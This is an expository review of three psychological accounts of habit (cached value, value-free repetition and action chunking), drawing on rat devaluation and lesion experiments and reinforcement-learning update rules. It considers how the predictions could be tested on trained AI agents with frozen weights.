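# Three accounts of habit (cached value, value-free repetition and action chunking) and what they predict for trained AI agents

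## Habits, goals and trained policies: the background

Psychologists who study animal learning call an action a habit when an animal keeps performing it after its outcome has lost its value. In the standard example, a hungry rat learns over several days to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenter then moves the rat to a plain cage, lets it eat the same pellets there, and injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After two or three such meals, the rat eats far fewer pellets. The experimenter then returns it to the lever, which no longer delivers anything. Some rats press less than rats that never fell ill, but others press just as much even though they have learned to avoid the pellets.

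Psychologists and neuroscientists have offered three accounts of why a rat would keep pressing a lever after this has stopped being useful. The same question arises for AI agents. Developers train them by rewarding them, having them copy demonstrations or having them predict text, and it seems possible that any of these methods could leave an agent with a behavior that is no longer useful. It is not obvious which account fits which kind of agent.

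### The tests

The procedure with the pellets is called outcome devaluation. Researchers train an animal to earn an outcome, make the outcome worthless, then test whether the action continues. The test works because the rat learned in separate places that pressing the lever brings pellets (in the box) and that pellets are bad (in the cage). It has never pressed the lever and received a pellet it disliked. So if it presses less when it returns to the box, it has presumably combined the two lessons, expecting pellets from the lever but no longer wanting them. Such pressing is a goal-directed action, which the animal chooses because of the outcome it expects and that outcome's current value. If the rat presses as much as a healthy one, the pellets' current value seems to play no part, and researchers call the pressing habitual.

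Withholding the outcome in an extinction test also matters, because it keeps the animal from learning anything new about the outcome's worth. If pellets still came, the rat would soon taste one and have a direct reason to stop, so even an animal with no foresight would slow down. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, ran the test both ways on the same animals. Twenty rats learned which of two levers to press depending on which combination of sound and light was on. Ten then had pellets followed by illness on three days, while the other ten had a harmless salt injection. Without pellets, the two groups pressed at similar rates. In a later session with pellets, the rats with the aversion pressed less. The second result also shows that the illness had made the rats averse to the pellets, which an experimenter needs to know before interpreting the first.

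This pattern is common. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) note in *Hierarchical Action Control* that even extensively trained actions drop quickly once the devalued food follows them, and that the insensitivity appears only in extinction, when no food is delivered. So a habitual rat can stop, but what it learned about the food in the other cage isn't enough to make it stop.

Contingency degradation breaks the link between the action and the food without changing the food's value. Pellets arrive whether or not the rat presses the lever, so pressing gains it nothing. In a harsher version, the omission test, pressing reduces the food the animal gets. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, gave mice a free sweet drink every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the clock. The mice had already trained for either two or seven days on a lever that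 delivered a drink only after unpredictable waits averaging 30 seconds. Those trained for seven days pressed more during the omission test and earned fewer drinks. They had also failed a devaluation test, in which each mouse drank its fill of the flavour it had worked for and was then offered the lever without any drink. The mice trained for two days pressed less after filling up on that flavour than after filling up on another one, while those trained for seven days showed no such difference.

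By the usual standard, an action is goal-directed only if it responds both to changes in the outcome's value and to changes in how much the outcome depends on the action.

### From Thorndike to Adams and Dickinson

The idea that an animal might act without any thought of the outcome is much older than these tests. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) proposed two laws that were meant to cover all learning. Under the law of effect, a response closely followed by satisfaction becomes more firmly connected with the situation and so more likely to recur there, while discomfort weakens the connection. Under the law of exercise, the connection strengthens the more often, the more vigorously and the longer the animal makes the response in that situation. Thorndike tried to define satisfaction without guessing at the animal's feelings, describing a satisfying state as "one which the animal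 does nothing to avoid". He also thought that frequency could outweigh reward, so that an indifferent response made often might become more closely connected with the situation than a more satisfying one made rarely. He withdrew the law of exercise in 1929, after finding that practice alone did not strengthen a connection, but the modern account of habit as value-free repetition in effect brings it back.

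Under both laws, the animal learns nothing about the outcome of its action. Food only strengthens the connection between the box and pressing, so making the food disgusting later should not affect pressing.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found otherwise. Their hungry rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received another food free. One group then acquired an aversion to the earned food, and the control group acquired an aversion to the free food. In the extinction test, the first group pressed less than the control group. This held whether the two foods came on separate days or alternated within a session, and later sessions confirmed that the two aversions were similarly strong. Rats evidently do learn something about the particular food that pressing a lever produces.

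The following year Adams reported that rats could lose this sensitivity after long training, the source of the familiar link between habit and overtraining. The link is not very reliable. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, cite many studies in which actions stayed sensitive to their outcomes after extensive training. Habits seem to form more readily when the animal has only one response available and when reward depends more on elapsed time than on the number of presses, but these conditions don't always produce them.

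### What failing the test leaves open

"Habit" has thus come to mean an action that fails a test for goal-directed control. Balleine and Dezfouli object that this asserts a null hypothesis, because the experimenter infers a habit from finding no difference between control animals and animals for which the outcome was devalued. But an animal can also fail the test because it is confused or forgetful, or because it has trouble connecting what it knows about the outcome with what it wants.

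The animal may also not have found out yet that the food is bad. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments in which one bout of illness reduced lever pressing only if the rat had tasted the sucrose again afterwards. Robert Rescorla got a reduction without the second tasting, so this does not hold for every set-up. Eder and Dignath suggest that an animal may also press a lever that no longer delivers food, to check whether the food has really stopped.

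In experiments with people, the attempt to devalue an outcome can fail. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) trained 107 students to earn money by pressing keys, then told them that one of the outcomes now meant a loss. The 36 students who adjusted their pressing least also rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant than the other 71 did. Some of them may have misunderstood the instructions and still been trying to earn money.

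Turner and Balleine could at least rule out general confusion in their rats, because each animal kept pressing the lever that matched the sound and light of the moment. That is a positive sign that a stimulus controls the response. It still leaves open what goes on between the stimulus and the press, and here the three accounts part ways:

- The action carries a cached value, a stored estimate of the reward that used to follow it, and an illness that happened away from the lever has not changed that estimate.
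- The rat presses out of value-free repetition: it has often pressed in that box, and each press strengthened the tendency regardless of what came of it.
- Pressing belongs to an action chunk, a sequence such as "press the lever, then go to the food tray" that the rat selects as one unit and carries out without evaluating the steps.

Cached value has been the dominant account of habit in computational work. *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, traces this to a parallel that researchers drew with two families of learning algorithm. Model-based algorithms use knowledge of how the environment works and what each action leads to, while model-free algorithms use only the rewards that followed an action before. Researchers likened model-based algorithms to goal-directed choice and model-free algorithms to habit, and the terms are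 now often interchangeable. Miller and his co-authors think the match is poor, since on an older understanding of habit, repetition alone is enough to form one. In Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's *Habits without Values*, a model that directly strengthens recently taken actions, without recording their outcomes, reproduces insensitivity to both devaluation and contingency degradation.

Balleine and Dezfouli are among those who favour the action-chunking account. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) gives the everyday example of a regular tea drinker who decides once to make tea, after which putting the bag in the pot leads to pouring in the water, and that leads to filling the cup. The three accounts are compatible, and an animal could well have habits of more than one kind.

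### Policies and their training

In AI, an agent's policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Researchers often write it π(a | s), for action *a* in situation *s*. In a video game, the situation is the picture on the screen and the actions are the buttons. For a robot arm, the situation might be a camera image and the position of each joint, and the actions are movements. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are the numbers that determine these probabilities.

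In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and training shifts the weights so that actions with better results become more likely. The reward is a signal to the training procedure, and the policy may never receive it as input. This makes it somewhat different from the rat's pellet, which is an outcome, an event in the world whose value to the rat can change quickly. In a game that gives one point of reward per coin, the coin corresponds to the pellet.

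Many systems train an actor and a critic together, either as two networks or as two parts of one. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Suppose the critic predicts 5 more points, and the agent then jumps a ditch and earns 8. The jump led to 3 points more than the average predicted for that situation. This difference is called the advantage, and because it is positive, training makes the agent more likely to jump there. If the agent had earned 2 points instead, training would have made the jump less likely. The critic's role is to help train the actor, so developers can usually discard it afterwards and deploy the actor alone.

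Behaviour cloning needs no reward. It uses a record of what a demonstrator, such as a human driver, did in each situation. Training raises the probability the network gives to the recorded action. Next-token prediction applies the same procedure to text. A token is a word or a piece of one, the situation is the text so far, and the recorded action is the token that came next. Developers first train language models this way, then commonly add reinforcement learning.

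### Frozen weights and context

A rat's brain changes while it is ill and can change again with every lever press, but developers usually fix a network's weights before they release it. The same input then gives the same probabilities however long the agent runs. Anything the agent learns in use has to be stored in its context (the text or observations it currently receives as input) or in some form of memory, such as an internal state that carries over from one step to the next or notes that it writes to a file and later reads back. Clearing both the context and the memory returns the agent to its state at the end of training.

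This affects what a devaluation test can show. Suppose an agent collected coins throughout training, and coins have since become worthless. If the agent has no memory and nothing on the screen marks the change, it will keep collecting them, because its input and weights are the same as before. Even a goal-directed agent would do this, because it couldn't find out that coins had lost their value. Changing only the reward program makes no difference either, since frozen weights no longer respond to reward.

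The experimenter has to put the information that coins are now harmful where the network can use it, perhaps in a sentence in its instructions or in an earlier episode, still in the context, in which coins did harm. The experimenter could also unfreeze the weights and train the network further on coins alone, away from the task, which is closer to what happened to the rat in the plain cage.

The extinction test also works for trained agents with a similar adjustment. Withholding the pellets keeps the rat from learning about them during the test. A frozen agent with a long context might still register a run of bad outcomes in that context and change course partway through, much as the rats did when the pellets came back. The experimenter would then be measuring its response to feedback.

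### Learning history and computation at the time of action

How an agent acquired a disposition is a separate question from what it computes when it acts. In Thorndike's law of effect, satisfaction strengthens certain connections between situations and responses, but when the animal acts, its behavior depends only on how strong those connections are. Reward likewise shapes an actor trained with a critic, but the training method alone doesn't determine whether the actor estimates reward when it acts. It might work like Thorndike's animal, without any such estimate, or it might have learned to estimate reward because doing so helped it choose well.

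The way a behaviour is learned may not determine whether it is goal-directed. In the scheme that Miller and his co-authors propose, the habit system strengthens every action the animal takes often, including actions that the goal-directed system chose. A rat could begin pressing a lever because it wants pellets, and repeated pressing would build a tendency to press that doesn't depend on the pellets. Conversely, a network trained by behaviour cloning only to copy a strong chess player might come to predict the player's moves better by working out what each move leads to, and so learn to plan.

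The three accounts differ in whether they concern learning or action. Value-free repetition is mainly a claim about learning, that doing something strengthens the tendency to do it. Chunking mostly concerns what the agent selects when it acts and whether it evaluates anything along the way. A chunk could form through reward or through practice alone. Cached value concerns both learning and action, since past rewards set the value estimate and the agent then uses that estimate to choose. A case for cached value in a network therefore has to show both that the network learned from reward and that it uses the estimate when it acts.

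## The three accounts as learning rules, and what each predicts

Each account consists of two rules, one for what changes after an action and one for how the animal picks its next action. All three can explain why a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. They make different predictions about what the rat does next, for example when the unwanted food starts to arrive or when something changes halfway through a familiar routine.

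### Cached value

Daw, Niv and Dayan gave this account its standard form in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005). They reduced the lever box to a small decision tree. The rat starts in a state where it can press the lever or go to the food tray. Pressing drops a pellet into the tray and puts the rat in a new state, where going to the tray gets the pellet. If the rat goes to the tray without pressing first, it gets nothing.

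To choose well, the rat needs to estimate how much reward each action will eventually lead to. Q(s, a) usually denotes the reward the rat can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and makes the best choices afterwards. The rat could get this number by planning or by looking it up.

A planner remembers what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth, and calculates Q when it needs it. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, write the calculation as:

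Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + max Q(s′, a′)]

Here T is the probability that the action leads to state s′, R is the reward for getting there, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available in s′. The sum is over all possible next states. If pellets become worthless, R drops at the end of the tree, so the next calculation gives the lever a lower value, even if the rat hasn't touched it since.

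A cache keeps only the finished number. In Q-learning, a common algorithm of this kind, the agent adjusts the number after each action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The part in square brackets is the prediction error. It is the difference between what the agent has just found (the reward *r* plus the stored value of the best next action) and the value it had stored before. The learning rate α sets how much of the error is added to the stored value. Suppose pressing a lever has a stored value of 0.5 and reliably earns food worth 1, and α is 0.1. For simplicity, pressing and collecting the food count as one step. The prediction error is then 0.5, and the stored value rises to 0.55. After the next press it rises to 0.595, and with enough presses it approaches 1.

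The agent can update the value of pressing the lever before the food arrives, using the stored value of the next state as an estimate of the reward to come. This is called bootstrapping. It takes little computation, but the effect of a change in reward spreads back only one step at a time. If food stops coming, the value of going to the tray has to fall before the value of pressing can.

The stored number also contains nothing about pellets. In Morris and Cushman's example, a driver who relies on cached values has learned that turning left at an intersection is good, but not which street it leads to. Daw and colleagues point out that their caching agent can eat the food, find it bad and lower the value of the state in which it eats, but the value of pressing doesn't change until the agent presses again and gets the bad food.

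They use the softmax rule to choose actions, under which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × Q(s, a)). Raising β makes the choice less random, so the agent picks the highest-valued action more often. With β at 5, an agent choosing between a lever worth 1 and an alternative worth 0 presses the lever about 99% of the time.

### When the cache takes over from the planner

Rats evidently can plan, since moderately trained rats pass the devaluation test. So the account also needs a rule for choosing between the planner and the cache, a choice researchers call arbitration. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses whichever estimate is less uncertain. In their model, each controller has a probability distribution over the true value of an action, and the agent uses the mean of the distribution with the smaller variance. Uncertainty here means not knowing the odds, so a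 lever that delivers a reward on half of all presses can have a value of 0.5 with no uncertainty.

The two controllers are uncertain for different reasons. The planner makes better use of scarce data, because one observation immediately affects its estimates for every earlier action. A cache needs more experience before the same observation affects its values for those actions. But Daw and colleagues assume that each step of search adds some computational noise that training cannot remove, while looking up a stored value adds hardly any. They also assume that both controllers allow for changes in the task, so old experience gradually counts for less and neither controller becomes completely certain.

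In their simulations, the planner's estimates are more certain than the cache's early in training. With more training, the cache's estimates become more certain for pressing the lever, which is two steps from the food, and pressing stops responding to devaluation. The planner's estimates remain more certain for going to the tray, which is only one step from the food. They also remain more certain for pressing when two actions earn two different foods, because the agent's experience is then spread over more possibilities. This fits the finding that habits form more readily when an animal has only one response available.

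Arbitration also offers a different explanation for why the rats needed to taste sucrose again after their illness before they pressed less. The standard explanation is that the rat has to learn the food's new value by tasting it. Daw and colleagues suggest that the planner already has the new value and that tasting makes its estimate more certain, so the planner controls behavior instead of the cache. If they are right, rats with a disabled caching system shouldn't need the second taste.

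Some researchers think cached values are the wrong kind of explanation for habits. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* objects that model-free learning is driven entirely by the value of outcomes, whereas habits are supposed to be independent of outcomes. This seems right about learning, but not about an extinction test, where no food arrives and a cached value keeps affecting behavior whatever the food is now worth. The objection matters more in tests where outcomes do arrive. In *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning*, Dezfouli and Balleine (2012) apply it to the omission test, in which pressing a lever delays free food. A caching agent should get a negative prediction error when it presses and a positive one when it holds back. After long training it predicts its rewards almost perfectly, so both errors should be large and change its behavior quickly, but overtrained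 rats keep pressing.

A defender could reply that the learning rate falls when nothing has changed for a long time. A very low rate would explain the omission result, but it would also make overtrained rats slow to react when devalued food follows a press, and Balleine and Dezfouli report that they react quickly. The defender would then have to say that the planner takes control when bad food arrives but not when pressing delays good food. That is possible, but the equations above don't explain it.

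### Value-free repetition

The rule that Miller and colleagues propose has no reward term. Each action in a situation has a habit strength H, and after every choice the strengths change as follows:

- for the action taken, H ← H + α × (1 − H)
- for every other action, H ← H + α × (0 − H)

A version in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* starts all strengths at 0.5 and feeds them into the same softmax rule that Daw and colleagues use for values. With two actions and a learning rate of 0.1, one choice moves the strengths to 0.55 and 0.45. After twenty choices of the same action in a row, they are about 0.94 and 0.06. The chosen action's strength grows quickly at first and then levels off. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* notes that people's ratings of their own habit strength follow a similar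 curve.

On its own, this rule would lock in whatever the animal happened to do first, so something else has to produce sensible actions for it to copy. In Miller and colleagues' model, a goal-directed controller does this, and its choices strengthen habits just as the habit system's own choices do.

They show how control shifts between controllers in a simulation with two actions, A and B. For the first 1,000 trials, A earns a reward half the time and B never does, and then the probabilities swap. A weight sets how much each controller contributes to a choice.

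1. The goal-directed controller finds out that A is better and mostly chooses it. A's habit strength rises, and the weight on the goal-directed controller gradually falls.
2. After the swap, the goal-directed controller soon values B more highly. The habit system still favours A, and each further choice of A keeps that habit strong.
3. The reward the agent actually gets now falls out of line with the reward that goal-directed choice would get. This raises the weight on the goal-directed controller, and the agent starts to choose B more consistently.
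4. Only after many choices of B does the habit system come to favour it, long after the swap.

How long the last step takes depends on the learning rate, α. If A's habit strength is 1, B's is 0 and α is 0.01, the agent has to choose B 69 times in a row before B is the stronger habit. A's habit strength falls during this time only because the agent is choosing B, not because the rewards are missing.

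The scheme also changes what counts as a habit. Miller and colleagues would class cached values as goal-directed, along with planning, because both select actions by expected reward. If a rat presses a lever because of an outdated stored value, then on their account its goal-directed system is using old information, whereas most researchers would call the behavior habitual. The disagreement is partly about words, but cached-value learning and value-free repetition respond differently to reward, so experiments can distinguish them.

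### Action chunking

Dezfouli and Balleine's account has a planner but no cache. The planner can choose a single action or a sequence that it has come to treat as one action. *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2013) gives the example of someone choosing between a restaurant on this side of the road and one on the other side. If the planner chooses the far one, it starts a "crossing the road" habit, which consists of walking to the crossing, looking left and going over. Control then returns to the planner to choose from the menu.

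In the other two accounts, the planner and the habit system can each favor a different next action, and the agent has to resolve the conflict at every step. In the chunking account, the planner starts the habit, which then runs without further planning. Morris and Cushman describe the difference by saying that a chunk as a whole can have a value, but the elements inside it don't. In a task with two successive choices between left and right, their planner has six options at the start: the two single actions and the four possible pairs.

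Chunks form through a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Suppose an animal does A1, sees either a light or a tone, and then does A2. If A2 is always the best response, looking at the signal is a waste of time and the animal may as well run A1 and A2 together. If A2 is right after the light and wrong after the tone, running them together will sometimes cost it food. In the rule of Dezfouli and Balleine, a chunk forms when

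expected loss from not checking < average reward per second × seconds saved

Their simulations allow 400 milliseconds for a planned choice and 100 for the next step of a chunk, so the chunk saves 0.3 seconds. If A2 earns one drop of juice after the tone where another action would earn two, and the tone comes on half the trials, not checking for it loses half a drop on average. The chunk is then worth forming only if the animal is earning more than about 1.7 drops per second. If the tone came on just one trial in 20, the loss would be 0.05 drops, and earning one drop every six seconds would be enough.

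The animal can estimate the loss from its prediction errors while it is still choosing step by step. Once the chunk exists, the animal no longer evaluates the steps, so it computes no prediction errors for them and the estimated loss stops changing. A chunk that forms too early could therefore trap the animal in a bad routine for a long time. Dezfouli and Balleine deal with this by starting the estimated loss high and letting it fall slowly, so chunks appear only after a lot of training. A fall in average reward can still break up an existing chunk, because the time it saves is then worth less.

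A rat at a lever presses, goes to the tray, eats, and goes back to press again. *Habits as action sequences* (Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine, 2014) explains that this cycle can produce two chunks, "press, then go to the tray" and "go to the tray, then press". The second matters more because the food comes in the middle of it. Making the food disgusting doesn't change the planner's estimate for a sequence in which the food comes partway through, so the rat finishes at the tray and presses again.

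In the 2012 simulation, an agent that has made 3,000 action selections hasn't formed a chunk, and its pressing drops as soon as the food loses its value. After 9,000 selections, it has formed the chunk "go to the tray, then press", and it keeps pressing after devaluation until the chunk breaks up. Dezfouli and colleagues use the same idea to explain why rats with two levers stay goal-directed. If a rat sometimes presses the left lever after visiting the tray and sometimes the right, the tray visit has no fixed next step to form a chunk with, so the food stays outside any chunk.

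### Twenty presses without food

In a hypothetical experiment, two groups of rats have trained for long enough that the lever's stored value and the habit strength of pressing are both close to 1. Only one group then gets ill from the pellets, in another cage. Both groups return to the lever for an extinction test and press 20 times without food. The learning rate is 0.1 throughout.

**Cached value.** Each press without food is worth 0, so it lowers the stored value by a tenth, from 1 to 0.9, then to 0.81, and to about 0.12 after 20 presses. The missing food lowers the value equally in both groups and the illness doesn't change it, so the rats slow down at the same rate. With β at 5 and an alternative worth 0, the probability of pressing falls from 99% to about 65% in each group. An experimenter who compares the groups finds no difference and concludes that pressing is a habit.

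The decline is slower if pressing and going to the tray are separate steps and the food dispenser still clicks after each press. Each press then moves the lever's value towards the stored value of visiting the tray, which started at 1 and is still falling. After 20 rounds, the lever's value is about 0.39.

**Value-free repetition.** Pressing has a habit strength of 1, and each press keeps it there. It would fall only if the rats did something else in that situation. If habit strength alone controlled behaviour, a rat that always pressed would never stop, but real rats do stop pressing a lever that delivers nothing. The account can explain this only through the goal-directed controller, as in the reversal simulation. Once that controller has made the rat do other things often enough, the habit weakens too.

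Under **action chunking**, the prediction depends on whether the pellet comes after the chunk or inside it. If the rat is choosing the chunk "press, then go to the tray", the whole sequence leads to the pellet. The planner takes the pellet's new value into account, and the rats that now dislike pellets press less from the first minute. If the chunk is "go to the tray, then press", the pellet comes in the middle, and both groups press alike at first. But no food is coming, so average reward falls, and eventually there is no longer any benefit in saving time by chunking. The chunk breaks up, the planner evaluates pressing by itself, and the rats that dislike pellets should press less than the others late in the test. A cached value that falls equally in both groups wouldn't produce this late difference by itself, although a return to planning for some other reason could. Dezfouli and colleagues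 went on to look for the late difference in rats.

Now suppose the pellets do come during the test, and that a pellet is worth −1 after the illness, as in Dezfouli and Balleine's simulation. The ill rats' stored value moves towards −1 and drops below zero on the seventh press, while the healthy rats' stays at 1. Under value-free repetition, the bad pellets have no direct effect on habit strength, so stopping the rat again depends on the goal-directed controller.

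### Where the predictions come apart

Comparing the accounts takes care because reward and repetition usually go together. A lever that gives two pellets gets a higher cached value than a lever that gives one. Its habit strength will probably be higher too, because a goal-directed animal presses the better lever more often. To separate the accounts, the experimenter has to make the animal press both levers equally often. The levers should then still differ in cached value but not in habit strength.

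When an animal repeats an action many times without reward, the action gains no cached value, but its habit strength rises as fast as if every repetition had been rewarded. Whether a chunk forms depends on what other rewards the animal gets. If it gets none, saving time has no value and no chunk forms. If the setting is otherwise rich in reward, an unrewarded pair of actions could still become a chunk, provided that no better second step is available.

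Chunking differs most from the other two accounts in what it predicts when the situation changes in the middle of a sequence. An animal that selects each step separately, by cached values or habit strengths, will take its current situation into account. If it is instead in the middle of a chunk, it will carry out the next step even when the current signal indicates a different action. Dezfouli and colleagues call such errors slips of action, and say that the cached-value account doesn't predict them.

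This depends on what counts as the situation, though. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, model repetition by counting how often each action has followed the person's last two actions. If someone has pressed the left key 90 of the 100 times they had just pressed "left, right", the left key has a repetition bias of 0.9 the next time they make those two presses. The model weights this bias and a difference in learned values separately, then adds them. The bias is calculated without reward, and the person never commits to a whole sequence, but the model can still produce the usual next press when the screen calls for a different one. A slip in mid-sequence is therefore good evidence that earlier actions influence the next one, but weaker evidence that the person selected the sequence as a unit.

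Reaction times can help distinguish action chunking from the other two accounts. With the simulation's times of 400 milliseconds for a planned choice and 100 for each later press in a chunk, four separately planned button presses take 1.6 seconds of decision time. A chunk of four takes 0.7 seconds, 0.4 of it before the first press. Cached values and habit strengths are also quick to use, but equally quick at every practised step, so they don't predict a longer pause at the start of a sequence than inside it.

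| Manipulation | Cached value | Value-free repetition | Action chunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger reward in the past, with equal numbers of presses | Stronger tendency to press | No difference | Planner prefers the sequence that pays more; a richer setting also makes chunks more likely to form |
| Repetition without reward | No value builds up | Habit grows as usual | No chunk forms unless the animal earns reward elsewhere |
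| Devalued outcome follows the action | Value falls with each experience | No direct effect; the goal-directed controller has to stop the action | Immediate change if the outcome ends the sequence; if it comes inside, change only when the chunk breaks up |
| Situation changes in mid-sequence | Best-valued action for the new situation | Most practised action for the new situation | Next step of the old sequence, even if it is wrong |
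| Reaction times | Fast at every practised step | Fast at every practised step | Slow before the sequence, fast within it |

### Which predictions suit a frozen network

Several of these predictions involve numbers that change during the test, which can't happen if the network's weights are frozen. They are the fall in stored value from 1 to 0.12, the effect of meeting the devalued outcome, the slow weakening of a habit when the agent does other things, and the break-up of a chunk when average reward drops. Testing any of them directly requires continued training. If a frozen agent changes course during the test, the change comes from its context or memory, not from any of the three update rules.

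Testing the effects of past reward and of unrewarded repetition also requires learning, but the learning can happen before the test. A developer could train two copies of a network so that both take an action equally often during training but earn different rewards for it, then freeze both and compare them. But in reinforcement learning, the copy with the larger reward will tend to take the action more often unless the developer controls which actions it takes.

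The mid-sequence test can be run unchanged on a frozen network. The experimenter lets the agent begin a familiar routine, changes what it observes partway through, and records whether the next action fits the new observation or the old routine. Reaction times are less useful because many networks do the same amount of computation for every action, practised or not. The experimenter can instead test whether the agent chooses its later actions before receiving the observations that should determine them.

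## Animal experiments on devaluation, action sequences and dopamine

Goal-directed actions and habits depend on partly different brain circuits, and neuroscientists can disable one while sparing the other. Both circuits run through the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain that receives input from most of the cortex and helps select actions. Habits require the dorsolateral striatum (its upper outer part), while goal-directed actions require the dorsomedial striatum (its upper inner part) and the prelimbic cortex, a frontal area that sends signals to the dorsomedial striatum.

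### Lesions

Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, trained intact rats and rats with dorsolateral lesions to press a lever for sucrose. A press produced sucrose only after some time had passed, a schedule that tends to produce habits. They then used lithium chloride to give some of the rats an aversion to sucrose, and these rats ate less of it whether or not they had a lesion. Lesioned rats with the aversion also pressed the lever less than lesioned rats without it. Intact rats pressed at similar rates with or without the aversion, as Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2002) had already reported in *From habits to actions*.

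*Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) lists other kinds of damage that have the same effect: cutting off the dorsolateral striatum's dopamine supply, disconnecting that region from part of the amygdala, and disabling the infralimbic cortex, another frontal area. The infralimbic cortex has no direct connection to the dorsolateral striatum, so habits probably depend on quite a wide network of brain areas.

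Balleine and Dezfouli describe experiments in which damage to the goal-directed circuit had the opposite effect. Lesions of the dorsomedial striatum or the prelimbic cortex made rats' lever pressing less sensitive both to the food's value and to whether pressing produced it. Forgetfulness or confusion could produce the same result, so these rats aren't necessarily acting from habit.

The lesions show that there are at least two systems, because damage in one place removes what damage in the other spares. They don't show which learning rule the habit system follows. Whether the dorsolateral striatum stores cached values, habit strengths or action chunks, destroying it leaves the planner in control, and pressing responds to devaluation. Balleine and Dezfouli add that habits might control behavior in intact animals only because they are faster, in which case disabling them gives the planner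 time to act.

Maze experiments have the same ambiguity. In one design that Smith and Graybiel describe, a rat starts in the south arm of a cross-shaped maze and learns to turn right for food in the east arm. The experimenter then starts it in the north arm. A rat that has learned where the food is turns left, while an overtrained rat may turn right, into the west arm. The right turn depends on the dorsolateral striatum, but the rat could be making it because turning right has a high stored value, because it has turned right so often, or because the whole run has become one chunk.

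One lesion result helps separate the accounts. Intact rats soon stop pressing a lever that delivers devalued food, but Balleine and Dezfouli report that rats with a damaged or inactive goal-directed circuit may go on pressing for food they won't eat. This fits value-free repetition better than cached value. Under value-free repetition, the rat needs its goal-directed controller to stop pressing, whereas receiving the devalued food should lower a cached value directly. But in one of the two studies they cite, the damage was to the amygdala, which helps animals learn what a food is worth, so those rats may also have lost the information needed to update a cached value.

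### Sequences and the presses inside them

The best-known evidence for chunking comes from an experiment by Sean Ostlund and colleagues. Rats learned to press two levers, and the order of the presses determined which of two foods they got. The researchers then devalued one food or, in a separate test, delivered it whether or not the rats performed the sequence that earned it. According to Balleine and Dezfouli, the rats performed that sequence less in both tests, but their individual presses did not change in the same way.

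The individual presses are weaker evidence than they look, because each lever belonged to both sequences. Neither lever led only to the unwanted food, so even a rat with no habits would have had little reason to avoid either one. The rats could hold back one order of presses while continuing with the other, which is more informative because it suggests that they were choosing between sequences.

The everyday sequence of pressing a lever and then checking the food cup gave a more puzzling result. In *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval*, Halbout, Marshall and colleagues (2019) taught rats to press two levers for two different rewards, then devalued one of the rewards. They sorted the presses by whether the rat then went to the food cup. In earlier sessions with a single lever, most of these visits came within 2.5 seconds of a press.

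The rats pressed the devalued lever less than the other one, so pressing as a whole was goal-directed. But devaluation reduced presses followed by a visit to the cup less than it reduced presses without one, so the rats checked the cup after a larger share of their presses when they no longer wanted the outcome. If they had decided separately after each press whether to check the cup, that share should have fallen. Halbout and colleagues conclude that the rats sometimes pressed as a single action and sometimes performed "press, then approach" as a chunk.

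This supports chunking in general, but it is hard to explain with Dezfouli and Balleine's version. In their model, the planner should choose "press, then approach" less as soon as the food at the end of it loses its value. Balleine and Dezfouli suggest that the chunk kept a higher value than the single press, but it isn't clear why it would, since both earn the same food. The rats may instead have been running a longer chunk with the food in the middle, or pressing may have triggered the approach, as one link in a chain, without the planner choosing the pair.

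An experiment that Balleine and Dezfouli describe supports the idea of links. Rats learned to alternate two actions, so that the first action and its food always came before the second action and a different food. Both actions then stopped producing food, and the rats stopped performing them. When the experimenters gave them the first food for free, the rats performed the second action. They should have performed the first if the food had reminded them of the action that used to produce it. The food was acting as a signal for the next step, and devaluing it didn't weaken the effect. "Go to the tray, then press" could work this way, with food from the tray prompting the next press.

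Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine also found a late effect of devaluation, as chunking predicts. Overtrained rats' pressing became more sensitive to the food's value as extinction went on, presumably because the chunk was breaking up.

### A sequence of five nose pokes

In *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum*, Turner, Svegborn and colleagues (2022) built a task in which chunking is the best strategy. A rat had to poke its nose into five holes from left to right, with no lights to guide it, and got a sucrose pellet at the end. In the final version, a rat that made a mistake had to wait five seconds and start again from the first hole.

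With practice, the rats' timing came to look like that of a chunk. They stayed longest in the first hole, sped up through the next three, and slowed a little at the last, just before collecting the pellet. Their timing also became less variable.

Dorsomedial striatum lesions helped rats learn the task, while dorsolateral lesions hindered them. By the end of training, the dorsomedial group completed 117 correct sequences on average and the dorsolateral group 67. The dorsolateral group spent longer in the first two holes but moved through the later ones as fast as the dorsomedial group, so the dorsolateral striatum may matter more for starting a sequence than for carrying it out. The goal-directed circuit seems to interfere with this kind of learning, though lesions of the prelimbic cortex, another part of that circuit, made no difference.

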